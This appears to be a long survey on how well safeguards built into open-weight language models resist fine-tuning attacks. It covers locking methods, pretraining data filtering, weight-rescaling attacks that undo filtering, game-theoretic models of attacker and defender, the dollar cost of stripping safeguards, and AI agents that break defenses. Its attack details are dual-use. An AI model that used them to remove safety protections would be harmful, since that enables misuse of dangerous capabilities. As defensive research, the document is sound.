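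DLR-Lock exploits the fact that training a model takes more memory than running it. A computer that only runs a model can discard each intermediate result once the next layer has used it, but during training it has to store those results to compute the gradient. DLR-Lock replaces one large block in every layer with a chain of about 140 thin layers that has roughly as many weights in total. The developer trains each chain to imitate the block it replaces, then trains all the chains together to match the original model's outputs.

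Sakamoto and colleagues prove that κ grows at least in proportion to d/r, where d is the width of the model's internal signals and r is the width of the thin layers. In their smallest model, d/r is 1,024/32 = 32. But the proof assumes that the attacker stores every intermediate result. An attacker can instead use a standard method that stores only some results and recomputes the rest, which adds about a third to the arithmetic. The proof doesn't cover this method, so the case for DLR-Lock rests on measurements.

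In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned locked and original versions of Qwen3 models on Wikipedia text and compared the computation needed to reach the same loss. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the locked version needed at least 6.4 times as much arithmetic and 109 times as many GPU-hours. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 13.3 and 189. The GPU-hour figures overstate the lasting increase because an attacker could use faster software, so the true factor for each model probably lies between its arithmetic and GPU-hour figures.

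The protection was weaker on harmful questions and answers. From smallest to largest, three models that the team had pretrained itself needed 3.2, 2.2 and 1.9 times as many training tokens when locked. The team measured only the loss, not whether the models' answers were harmful. When the task was to classify movie reviews as positive or negative, the locked models needed about as many steps as the originals, so the only remaining protection was that each step took 15 to 29 times as long.

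These factors are all upper estimates of κ, because κ is defined by the cheapest possible attack. Sakamoto and colleagues did try several adaptive attacks. One of them, LoRA on the parts of the model that DLR-Lock does not modify, never matched the loss of the unlocked model.

The lock also lowered the Qwen3 models' MMLU scores, from 40.3% to 36.8% for the smallest and from 73.0% to 58.1% for one with 8 billion parameters, so the larger one clearly fails the definition's other condition. Sakamoto and colleagues blame a limited training budget and not having Qwen3's original training data. Both explanations are plausible, but the models they pretrained themselves don't help test them, because those models scored close to chance on MMLU even before locking.

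An attacker can reverse DLR-Lock by training ordinary blocks to imitate the thin chains. In the team's experiment on the smallest Qwen3 model, this took about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, slightly more than the 6.3 × 10¹⁸ needed for locking and about 50 times as many as one ordinary fine-tuning run. The recovered model was still improving when training stopped, so a full recovery would take more computation. Attackers without the data used for locking got worse results with the same amount of computation.

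Needing fifty times the compute of fine-tuning is a real obstacle for someone with one task and one GPU. But a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish the attack in about five hours, not counting the time to run the locked model as a teacher. The attack also has to succeed only once, because after one person publishes the unlocked weights, everyone else can fine-tune them with the usual amount of compute. DLR-Lock gives no protection if the original weights are already public, as Qwen3's are.

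### Locks that depend on a secret

*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the developer update only a chosen part of the weights during pretraining, 70% in the experiments, and leave the rest at their random starting values. The developer then publishes all the weights but hides from attackers which ones it trained. Someone who fine-tunes the model without this information will change both trained and untrained weights, which is supposed to disturb what the model has learned.

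The theoretical argument assumes that the pretraining loss is flat in the directions of the trained weights and curved in the directions of the untrained ones. From this, Wang and colleagues conclude that a small fine-tuning step of size η raises the pretraining loss by at least cη², for some positive constant c. Their derivation gives a change of roughly

−aη + bη²

where b is positive. They concede that a has no guaranteed sign. If it is positive, a small enough step lowers the loss, because η² shrinks faster than η, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The pretraining loss is also the wrong thing to measure for an attacker who cares only about a new task.

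In tests by Sakamoto and colleagues on a model with 1.1 billion parameters, fine-tuning without the secret list still worked, but less well than on an ordinary model. It raised the protected model's accuracy at classifying movie reviews from about 51% to 76%, while the ordinary model reached 83%. On a question-answering test, the protected model reached 64% and the ordinary one 79%. The researchers point out that both models scored near chance on yes-or-no tasks before fine-tuning, which makes it hard to tell whether the method preserves quality. They also suspect that an attacker could find the untrained weights from statistics such as their size.

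Other locks use a secret key that the model needs to work at all. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) reports that accuracy drops almost to chance without the key, while authorized users can fine-tune the model normally. The tests covered image and text classifiers, not generative models. A developer could use such a lock to share a model with selected customers, but not to protect one meant for public use, because the public would need the key and publishing it would remove the protection.

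Rosati and colleagues leave two techniques to future work: hardware attestation, in which a chip proves which software it is running, and functional encryption, which lets a user compute one permitted function of encrypted data and learn nothing else. To prevent retraining, either technique would have to stop users from freely reading and changing the weights, so the model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense. Users would still see the model's outputs, and an attacker with enough money could distill a new model from them.

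## Does filtering the training data make a model harder to misuse?

Filtering usually makes a model harder to misuse than a defense added after training does, but an attacker with the right text can still undo it easily. Fine-tuning can quickly undo safety training because safety training leaves a model's harmful abilities in place, under something like the wrapper that Jain and colleagues found. If the developer removes the relevant documents before pretraining, the model never gains the knowledge, so the attacker has to teach it from the beginning, which should take more text and more training.

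*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* ranks filtering among the most durable defenses now available. But a failed filter is hard to correct. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may not discover the failure until the end of a long training run, and may then have to train the model again.

### The Deep Ignorance models

The main experiment comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all the data and the others on versions from which they had removed text related to biological weapons. Because the models were otherwise alike, any difference in their knowledge came from the filter.

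The filter has two stages. A program first searches every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from biology papers. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the training data. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those it classifies as relevant to biological threats. The keyword search takes almost no computation and the classifier runs on only about one document in twelve, so the whole filter used 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

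The researchers also tried a stronger version that skips the classifier and removes every document the keyword search flags. This removed 8.42% of the documents used in pretraining and 9.36% of those used in a final stage of training on higher-quality text. A weaker version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 4.96% of the documents there.

The keyword search is crude. On a test set in which about a third of the documents were relevant to biological threats, it caught 98% of them, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Relevant documents are probably much rarer on the web, so most of what the strong filter removed was probably harmless too. Removing it lowered the MMLU score only slightly, from 44.9% without filtering to 43.2% with the strong filter and 44.8% with the weak one. But these models were not very capable for their size, and filtering might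 harm a stronger model more.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that a model can beat the 25% expected from random guessing on WMDP-Bio without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three language models all got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right when shown only the answer options. A model's score in the forties on the full test is therefore weak evidence of knowledge.

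The researchers dropped those 405 questions and also made a version of the test that hides the options from the model and compares the probability it assigns to each answer. On that version, the strong filter lowered the score from 36.3% to 24.4%, which is no better than chance. On the remaining multiple-choice questions, the score fell from 43.0% to 35.4%, so the filtered model either retained some knowledge or could still guess well.

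O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on papers about the filtered subjects. They report that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by circuit breaking could resist. Circuit breaking retrains a finished model so that harmful text no longer produces the activations it used to.

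Filtering also passed a test that TAR had failed. Fine-tuning the filtered models on unrelated Wikipedia articles did not restore their biology scores, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working under the same fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the knowledge was missing from the filtered models rather than hidden.

### What 10,000 steps cost an attacker

The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing the filter costs under $100 if the attacker already has suitable text. The attack used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as training the model did. Filtering is therefore still far from the ceiling described in the last section, where attacking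 a model costs as much as training a new one.

Even 10,000 steps may overstate the protection. O'Brien and colleagues ran all four of their long attacks at the same learning rate, and changing the learning rate had been enough to defeat other defenses. In the comparison by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, at the highest learning rate, a filtered model lasted only about twice as long as the most durable defense applied to a finished model. The two studies used different attacks and measures of success, so their step counts aren't directly comparable, but filtering had a much smaller advantage in the second.

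O'Brien and colleagues think attackers may find training text harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they are a fairly harmless stand-in for really dangerous material, which would be harder to assemble. But the $200,000 also paid for the test questions, and the 24,453 documents used in the attack were existing scientific papers, so gathering the text alone probably costs far less. Nobody has measured how much worse an attack works when the text is poorer.

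Maiwald and colleagues studied a case in which most of the relevant data is public. They trained protein language models, which learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, with and without proteins from viruses. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions of other proteins. The effect grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the removed data restored almost all the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this cost less than $80 in chip time.

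The computation needed for recovery did rise with model size, and the 3-billion-parameter model needed roughly 50 times as much as a model one-twentieth its size. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that recovery could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. However, they trained each model only once, and they observed the trend in models far smaller than the leading open-weight models.

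### When the attacker supplies the knowledge

A model can use information it has never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. They asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract.

Circuit breaking helped here because it made models worse at using the passage they were given. Combining it with filtering gave the best overall results across the attacks. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model and then gave it the passage, every defense they tested failed.

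They note that a person who can find the right passage can also read it, so the model adds only limited help. This argument is less reassuring when the model can find and combine dozens of papers and explain them to a beginner.

The team also tried teaching the models false information in place of what it had removed. It used a language model to rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, then added the altered papers to the final stage of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and on several tests it raised the biology scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

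### Where filtering has worked less well

Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's gpt-oss as a case in which filtering was ineffective. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI screened the pretraining data for hazardous content with filters made for GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well on biology tests.

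This is weak evidence against filtering. A model trained on half of a biology dataset can still learn most of its content, whereas the keyword search in *Deep Ignorance* caught nearly all the relevant documents in its test. The two OpenAI models may also have differed in many other ways, and the comparison did not include a version of gpt-oss trained on the full data. The result suggests that removing some of the data on a subject achieves little, but it provides almost no evidence about removing all of it. Wallace and colleagues also conclude, more hopefully, that if extra biology data makes so little difference, an attacker may not gain much by adding it back.

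Filtering has a clearer weakness against harms that require no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another project, one of which had been trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and it was easier to manipulate with prompts containing several examples of harmful answers.

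Their explanation is that filtering can suppress precise facts, which come from a small share of the training documents, but not simple propensities such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. A model can learn a propensity from a handful of examples. This is still a hypothesis, and the models were small, but it fits the 2023 demonstrations, in which 100 examples or fewer were enough to change how a model responded. Filtering can therefore limit the information an attacker gets from a model, but it probably can't stop the attacker from training the model to comply with harmful requests.

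Casper and colleagues add that filtering has worked better for whole fields of science than for niche topics within them. They also leave open whether it can help where dangerous and useful abilities overlap heavily. For example, someone defending a computer network needs to know much of what an attacker knows, so filtering out the attacker's knowledge would also make the model less useful to defenders.

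### Finer filters

Filtering whole documents is wasteful when only a few sentences matter. If an article on farming includes two sentences about vaccines, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead replaced individual tokens with a placeholder. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

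For the largest models, document filtering worsened predictions of medical text as much as cutting an unfiltered model's training computation by a factor of about 30, and removing tokens was equivalent to a cut by a factor of more than 7,000. Both factors grew with model size.

Resistance to fine-tuning improved much less. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, a method for removing knowledge from a finished model, by counting how much medical text an attacker needed to make each model match an unfiltered one. The attacker needed 13 times as much text after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. One likely reason for the gap between 7,000 and 13 is that an attacker can train on medical text alone, while ordinary pretraining data contains relatively little of it.

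In these tests, a model with little knowledge of a subject could still learn to refuse questions about it, but the result depended on how the training data was filtered. After the same refusal training, the model with tokens removed refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained on filtered documents did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

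*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data. It also used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text, taking one such training step after every 50 ordinary ones. The table shows how many tokens of medical text an attacker needed to make each model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Defense | Model with 113 million parameters | Model with 1.03 billion parameters |
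| --- | --- | --- |
| Document filtering | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with DETER | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

For the larger model, an attacker needed about 20 times as much text against DETER as against document filtering alone, and the model's general performance hardly suffered. The test was also fairer to the attacker than many earlier ones, because Glarou and Jaggi attacked each model at the learning rate that worked fastest against it and averaged the results over three runs.

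All these attacks were short. The larger model trained on about 20 billion tokens, and even the best defense in the table failed after an attack about 0.01% as long. Document filtering failed after 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. The figure for *Deep Ignorance* was 300 million tokens, but its models were larger and had to answer test questions, not just predict text. Step and token counts from different filtering studies therefore can't be compared directly.

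### Whether missing knowledge means slow relearning

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues directly challenged the *Deep Ignorance* result in October 2026, in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They took the unfiltered model and the one with the strong filter and rescaled some of their weights before fine-tuning them. Language models contain pairs of weight matrices, called queries and keys, that affect the output only through their product. Doubling all the query weights and halving all the key weights leaves every output the same but changes how fast the model trains, as with the pairs (1, 1) and (4, 1/4) in the last section.

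The researchers fine-tuned four versions of the models on 1,173 questions from WMDP-Bio and kept 100 other questions for testing. They ran each attack three times, with 293 updates per run.

| Model | Updates to first reach 60% on the training questions (median) | Final score, training questions | Final score, held-out questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
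| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling the filtered model closed the gap on the training questions (69.3% against 68.9%). Rescaling the unfiltered model made it learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though it had been trained on all the biology text. The paper concludes that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once an attacker can rescale the weights.

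The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The researchers used rescaling to speed up the filtered model but not the unfiltered one, so the 69.3% and 68.9% don't compare the two models under the same attack. If rescaling also speeds up the unfiltered model, the gap could reappear. On the held-out questions, the filtered model was still 6 points behind, but with only 100 questions a score can easily be off by 5 points by chance, so this gap may not be real. The scores also fluctuated during training. The filtered model typically passed 60% by update 150 but finished at 58.5% on average.

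The attack was also very different from the original one. The researchers trained on the benchmark's own questions, including most of the 405 that other models had answered from the options alone, so some of the improvement may come from learning how the test's writers phrase a correct answer. A model that learns this from a thousand questions has not necessarily learned the biology in 300 million tokens of papers. The researchers also used only the simplest form of gradient descent, in which every weight has the same learning rate. Their mathematical analysis of rescaling covers this method, but other training methods need a separate one. The experiment is a good reason to repeat the longer attacks on rescaled models, but it doesn't replace them. O'Brien and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply.

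The paper's theoretical argument is stronger than its experiment. Suppose the input x is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is always equal to x, and the model outputs ax, where a is its only weight. The developer releases it with a = 0. The output is then always 0 and reveals nothing about the correct answer, so the mutual information between them is zero. An attacker who fine-tunes the model minimizes the error

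½(a − 1)²

At a = 0 the slope of this error is −1, so one step with a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1, where every answer is correct. The model contained no information about the task, yet learned it in a single step. A proof that a model lacks some knowledge therefore can't guarantee, by itself, that relearning will be slow. Rosati and colleagues say this limits what a developer can certify but doesn't show that filtering is useless.

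The toy model learns so fast because the input already contains the answer. Many dangerous facts, such as arbitrary laboratory results, can't be deduced through general ability, so an attacker has to supply them. But other parts of a dangerous ability may follow easily from the ordinary biology that a filter leaves in. In another of the paper's experiments, a small language model with ordinary pretraining learned to recognize two categories of news story in about 75 updates, while one that started from random weights had not learned to do so after 1,000. The pretrained model had already learned most of what it needed, though sorting news stories requires few new facts.

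DETER independently supports the theoretical point. Its models and the models with document filtering alone had the same medical documents removed from ordinary training, and DETER's models then saw some of those documents during the suppression steps. DETER's models still took up to 20 times as much text to retrain, so their extra resistance must come from how the suppression steps arranged the weights rather than from missing information. Developers may therefore be able to build in more resistance than filtering provides. But TAR's resistance also depended on how its weights responded to training, and it disappeared when the attacker trained more gently. Rescaling DETER's models before attacking them would be a good test of whether their resistance lasts.

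## What would a stable outcome look like?

Game theorists call an outcome an equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. For open weights, that would mean the developer can't usefully improve the defense and the attacker can't find an easier way around it. Whether the contest can reach such a point depends largely on who moves first and what the other side can see.

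### Committing first

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, analyzed this kind of contest for spam. An email provider chooses a filter, and the spammer observes it and rewrites messages to get through. Economists call a leader-follower game of this kind a Stackelberg game. Write L_D(d, a) for the defender's loss and L_A(d, a) for the attacker's loss when the defense is d and the attack is a. Then

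a*(d) = the attack that minimizes L_A(d, a)

d* = the defense that minimizes L_D(d, a*(d))

The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defense, then chooses the defense that does best given the response to it. If several attacks suit the attacker equally well, the defender assumes the most damaging one. The chosen defense d* and the attacker's response a*(d*) form a Stackelberg equilibrium.

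When both sides move at the same time, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is a best response to the other's. The order of moves can change the result. Suppose the developer loses 10 if an attack succeeds and 2 in model quality if it adds a defense. The attacker gains 3 from success and spends 1 on the attack without the defense or 5 with it. The defense never stops the attack and only increases what the attacker has to spend.

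| | Attacker attacks | Attacker stays away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defense | Developer loses 10, attacker gains 2 | Developer loses 0, attacker gains 0 |
| Defense | Developer loses 12, attacker loses 2 | Developer loses 2, attacker gains 0 |

If the developer and the attacker choose at the same time, the developer saves 2 by skipping the defense, whatever the attacker does. The attacker therefore attacks, and the developer loses 10. If the developer commits first and the attacker can see the defense, the attacker stays away and the developer loses only 2. Moving first can help a developer deter attacks, provided the defense makes them not worth attempting.

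Brückner and Scheffer list three conditions under which a defender can safely play the Nash equilibrium: the attacker plays it too, there is only one, and the attacker knows nothing about the model the defender has chosen. A spammer who can test messages against the filter violates the last condition, and someone who has downloaded a model's weights violates it completely. The Stackelberg game therefore better describes an open-weight release.

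Stackelberg equilibria are hard to compute. Even the simplest version, with linear goals and limits, is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently. Brückner and Scheffer made progress because their spam filter was simple enough to describe the attacker's best answer with an equation. Nobody has such an equation for fine-tuning. TAR used simulated attacks as a rough substitute, but Qi and colleagues retested it and found better attacks by making small changes to the training.

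### Equilibria in the image contest

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, asked whether any single classifier could be the best possible defense against every attack on images. They proved that the game between attacker and defender has no pure equilibrium, where each side settles on a definite strategy, if the attacker faces even a small penalty for each image altered or for the size of the changes.

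In their argument, each side's best move changes the other's. Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs. The attacker does best by pushing every cat image near the boundary over to the dog side and leaving alone any image that is already misclassified. The only images left in the narrow strip on the cat side of the boundary are then dogs that the classifier mistakes for cats, so the defender does better by relabeling that strip "dog". This moves the boundary, and the old attack is no longer the best one. If attacking carries no penalty, the attacker loses nothing by moving the misclassified images too, and the contest can settle at a trivial equilibrium in which the defender cannot limit the damage.

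Pinot and colleagues also proved that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better in the worst case. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a mixture kept 55% accuracy under an adaptive attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training. I give the proof more weight than the test, because several earlier random defenses looked strong until someone averaged the attack over the random choices.

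Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, showed what happens when both sides can randomize. In their example, inputs are positions on a line. Half are at 0 and should be labeled "no". A quarter are at −1 and a quarter at 1, and these should be labeled "yes". The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One classifier labels an input "yes" only if it is left of −1/2, and another only if it is right of 1/2.

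Each classifier mislabels a quarter of the inputs without an attack and all of them under attack. The attacker beats the left-hand classifier by moving the inputs at 0 to −1 and those at −1 to 0, and the classifier already mislabels the inputs at 1. If the defender picks one of the two classifiers by a hidden coin flip, the error rate under attack falls to three quarters, because moving an input away from 0 fools only one of them.

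The attacker should flip a coin too. If they always moved the inputs at 0 to the right, the defender could use the left-hand classifier every time and cut the error rate to a half. When both sides flip coins, neither can gain by changing strategy, so this is a mixed Nash equilibrium.

Meunier and colleagues proved that the image game always has an equilibrium of this kind, at least approximately. However small a margin someone names, there are random strategies from which neither side could gain more than that margin by switching. In symbols,

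min over defenses of (max over attacks of error) = max over attacks of (min over defenses of error)

where both sides may randomize and "error" is the average error rate. (Strictly, the defender may only get arbitrarily close to the minimum.) The equation means that moving first costs the defender nothing if the attacker learns only the odds and not the result of the coin flip.

A stable outcome can still be bad for the defender, who mislabels three quarters of the inputs in this example. Mixed equilibria can also disappear when researchers include realistic costs. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) gave both sides explicit costs and payoffs and found that, for some values of these, the attacker does best by always attacking.

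### Publishing the weights reveals the coin flip

A classifier on a company's server can make a new random choice for every image, while a developer who releases a model makes the choice once and then publishes the result. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) makes the general point that, in practice, followers more often see the leader's actual move than the probabilities behind it. The developer could ship software that adds new randomness each time the model runs, but the attacker could switch it off.

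Suppose a developer has two equally good defenses, each of which fails only to its own attack, and picks one at random. Against an attacker with a single try who can't see the choice, the defense holds half the time. With the weights in hand, the attacker can try one attack on a copy and, if it fails, try the other on a fresh copy. If each attack costs $1,000, the average cost is $1,500 and success is certain. With k such defenses, the average number of tries is

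(k + 1) / 2

so ten defenses raise the average cost only to $5,500, and the developer has to invent ten good defenses to get there. If the attacker can tell from the weights which defense the developer used, the cost stays at $1,000.

A secret kept out of the release can protect a model much better if the attacker has to guess it exactly. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try. The secret list of trained weights proposed by Wang, Li and colleagues also has an enormous number, but attackers didn't need to guess the list because fine-tuning partly worked without it. A developer also can't replace a leaked secret in copies people have already downloaded.

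### An illustrative cost calculation

Since randomness adds little, the remaining way to deter an attacker is to make every route to a harmful model too expensive. Suppose an attacker values the harmful use at V dollars. The attacker goes ahead if

min(cost of removing the safeguard, cost of any alternative) < V

These figures are invented to illustrate this rule. Removing the safeguards from an ordinary open-weight model costs $100, all of it for computing, and a new defense raises the cost to $5,000.

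| Situation | Cheapest route | Who goes ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defense | $100 | Anyone with V above $100 |
| Defense, no comparable model available | $5,000 | Anyone with V above $5,000 |
| Defense, but a comparable model has ordinary safeguards | $100 | Anyone with V above $100 |
| Defense, but a comparable model has no safeguards | The cost of a download | Nearly anyone who wants to |
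| Defense, no comparable model, computing at an eighth of its old price | $625 | Anyone with V above $625 |

If no comparable model is available, the defense stops everyone whose V lies between $100 and $5,000. If a rival releases an equally capable model with ordinary safeguards, those people can use that model instead, however well the defense works. A defense therefore matters most on a model clearly ahead of other open models, and the benefit lasts only until another developer catches up.

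Cheaper computing erodes the protection more slowly. If the price halves every year, the $5,000 attack costs $625 after three years and falls below $100 during the sixth year. The defended model still costs 50 times as much to attack as the ordinary one, but the attacker compares the dollar cost with V, which doesn't fall when chips get cheaper.

The table also assumes that attackers don't share their results. Suppose 990 of 1,000 potential attackers have a V of $1,000 and the other ten have a V of $50,000. The defense stops the 990, but if one of the other ten posts the altered weights online, all 1,000 can download them. If attackers share, breaking the defense has to cost more than the highest V among those willing to publish the altered weights.

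Anthropic reported a case in which cost and value were nearly equal. In a simulation, two AI agents searched 2,849 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) with no known flaws. Both found two new flaws and built attacks worth $3,694. One of the agents, OpenAI's GPT-5, used $3,476 of computing, which would leave a profit of $218. A 7% increase in cost would wipe out that profit, and halving the cost would raise it to nearly $2,000. Many people who would misuse a language model aren't after money, so their V is much harder to estimate.

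Once a model is public, the computation needed to remove its safeguards can only stay the same or fall. Let A(t) be the set of attacks known at time t. The model's known resistance is

R(t) = the smallest cost of any attack in A(t)

Researchers can add to the set of known attacks, but nobody can remove one. If the cheapest known attack costs $5,000 and someone finds one that costs $8,000, the model's resistance stays at $5,000. If someone then finds one that costs $600, the resistance drops to $600 for good. Higher chip prices can temporarily raise the dollar cost, but no one can patch the copies already downloaded. Resistance measured at release is therefore an upper estimate of the model's later resistance.

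### Four ways the contest could end

Anyone who can compute the attacker's best response can get the outcome directly from the Stackelberg equations. Nobody can do this for open weights, so in practice the contest will have settled when new research stops changing the estimate of how few resources an attack needs. It could also never settle.

| Ending | What observers would see | What could upset it |
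| --- | --- | --- |
| A proven guarantee | Every attack covered by the proof costs at least the stated amount, and any cheaper attack falls outside its assumptions | A mistake in the proof, or an attack that the assumptions leave out |
| A known cost | Separate teams given the same budget get similar results, and the figures fall slowly | The discovery of a much cheaper attack |
| Agreement that safeguards in the weights do not hold | Researchers stop proposing them, and developers assume that attackers will remove them | A defense that survives years of outside attacks |
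| Endless defenses and breaks | New defenses do well in their designers' tests and badly in later ones, and the best confirmed resistance does not rise | A shared test that outsiders keep strengthening, or a loss of interest |

A guarantee that a defense will hold seems far off, because most mathematical results so far show limits on how much resistance a defense can add. A useful guarantee would have to cover every change an attacker might make to the weights, including changes that involve no training.

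Physical safes are rated by the effort needed to break into them. As Qi and colleagues explain, a safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert attacker using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Someone may still be able to open it, but a buyer can compare the 15 minutes with the value of the contents and the time before a guard arrives. A model might earn a similar rating if expert testers, with a fixed amount of computing and any published method, couldn't restore a dangerous ability while keeping the model useful.

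Such a rating would be less reassuring for a model than for a safe. A burglar risks being caught during the 15 minutes, but someone attacking a downloaded model can take as long as they like without setting off an alarm. The attack also has to succeed only once, because the altered model can be copied for everyone, whereas each safe has to be opened separately. A rating for models would have to be in money or computation rather than minutes, and it would need a date, because a model's known resistance can only fall.

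TamperBench, from Hossain and colleagues, is the closest thing to a rating laboratory, but its worst-case scores measure how harmful a model becomes after a set of attacks, not the minimum resources an attack needs to succeed.

If the field agreed that safeguards in the weights don't hold, the result would be an equilibrium. Attackers would remove any safeguard they met, and developers would have no reason to give up model quality for one. Research could continue on keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model and on preventing accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning. The field is partway there. Most researchers accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, but they disagree about how hard developers can make this.

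The literature of 2026 looks most like the endless cycle. Kuo and colleagues broke two defenses and proposed a new one in the same paper. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, from September 2026, introduced another defense and tested it against fixed fine-tuning attacks. In one of its two main tests, the designers tuned the attacker's learning rate on the undefended model and used the same rate against every defense. A real attacker would choose the rate that worked best against the defended model.

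*RepSelect*, from June 2026, included an attack described as adaptive, but it was weaker than ordinary fine-tuning in every case. An adaptive attacker can always fall back on ordinary fine-tuning, so the result shows that this attack was poor and adds little to the evidence that the defense works.

The cycle may continue partly because breaking a single defense earns little credit. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) write in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers don't usually count it as a contribution, so published attack papers tend to break eight or more defenses at once. A new defense can therefore go unchallenged for years because nobody has a reason to test it alone. The paper also reports that later analysis found over thirty published image defenses ineffective.

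### How a settled question can reopen

Cryptography has come closer than either AI contest to a stable outcome. Designers publish their schemes, experts try to break them for years, and the survivors become standards. Even this process gives provisional answers, as the history of HAWK shows. HAWK is a digital signature scheme (a method for proving who sent a message) designed to resist quantum computers. In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, the US standards agency NIST chose it as one of nine schemes to advance to the third round (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026).

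Less than eleven weeks later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, which had survived two years of expert review. An AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found the attack using about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography. The model found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics. Earlier work had proved that such a symmetry would allow an attack, but had left open whether anyone could find one.

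For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, but restoring their intended strength would require doubling the key length, and short keys were much of HAWK's appeal. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours of its public release, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme about 12 hours after that. The designers had had longer to consider the result, because Anthropic told them about it in June.

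Even before AI could do this work, researchers broke SIKE, another candidate, after it had reached the fourth round of an earlier NIST competition, using an attack that took an hour on a laptop. Years of failed attacks are evidence of strength only against the methods people tried, and a new method can make much of that evidence irrelevant.

The same Anthropic project also shows how a scheme can stay secure while attacks on it improve. The most common form of AES, a cipher that NIST adopted in 2001, scrambles data in ten rounds. The model made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, but that attack is still far too slow to use and doesn't work on the full cipher. Cryptographers routinely attack weakened versions of a scheme to see how much safety margin remains. Designers of open-weight defenses could similarly publish versions of different strengths and record which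 ones are broken.

Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who sees the timing as an opportunity because the world is only now moving to new cryptographic standards. Green argues that, in the best case, the problems that survive attacks by AI will deserve real confidence. NIST could drop HAWK before anyone depended on it. A model developer would get the same benefit only from attacks found before release.

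### AI systems that do the attacking

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues argued that no fixed program could replace a person who studies each defense and looks for its weak point. AI agents that read papers and write code are not fixed programs, and Carlini, Rando and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to test whether they could do this work. An agent receives the paper and code for an image defense and must produce altered images that the defended model misclassifies.

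The benchmark contains 51 real implementations of defenses and 24 simplified ones from a student course. The researchers started from more than 600,000 papers, narrowed these to 211 suitable defenses with public code, and could get only 46 of them to run. In the first version, from March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the real defenses. A different agent broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defenses, so success on the exercises was a poor guide to performance on research code.

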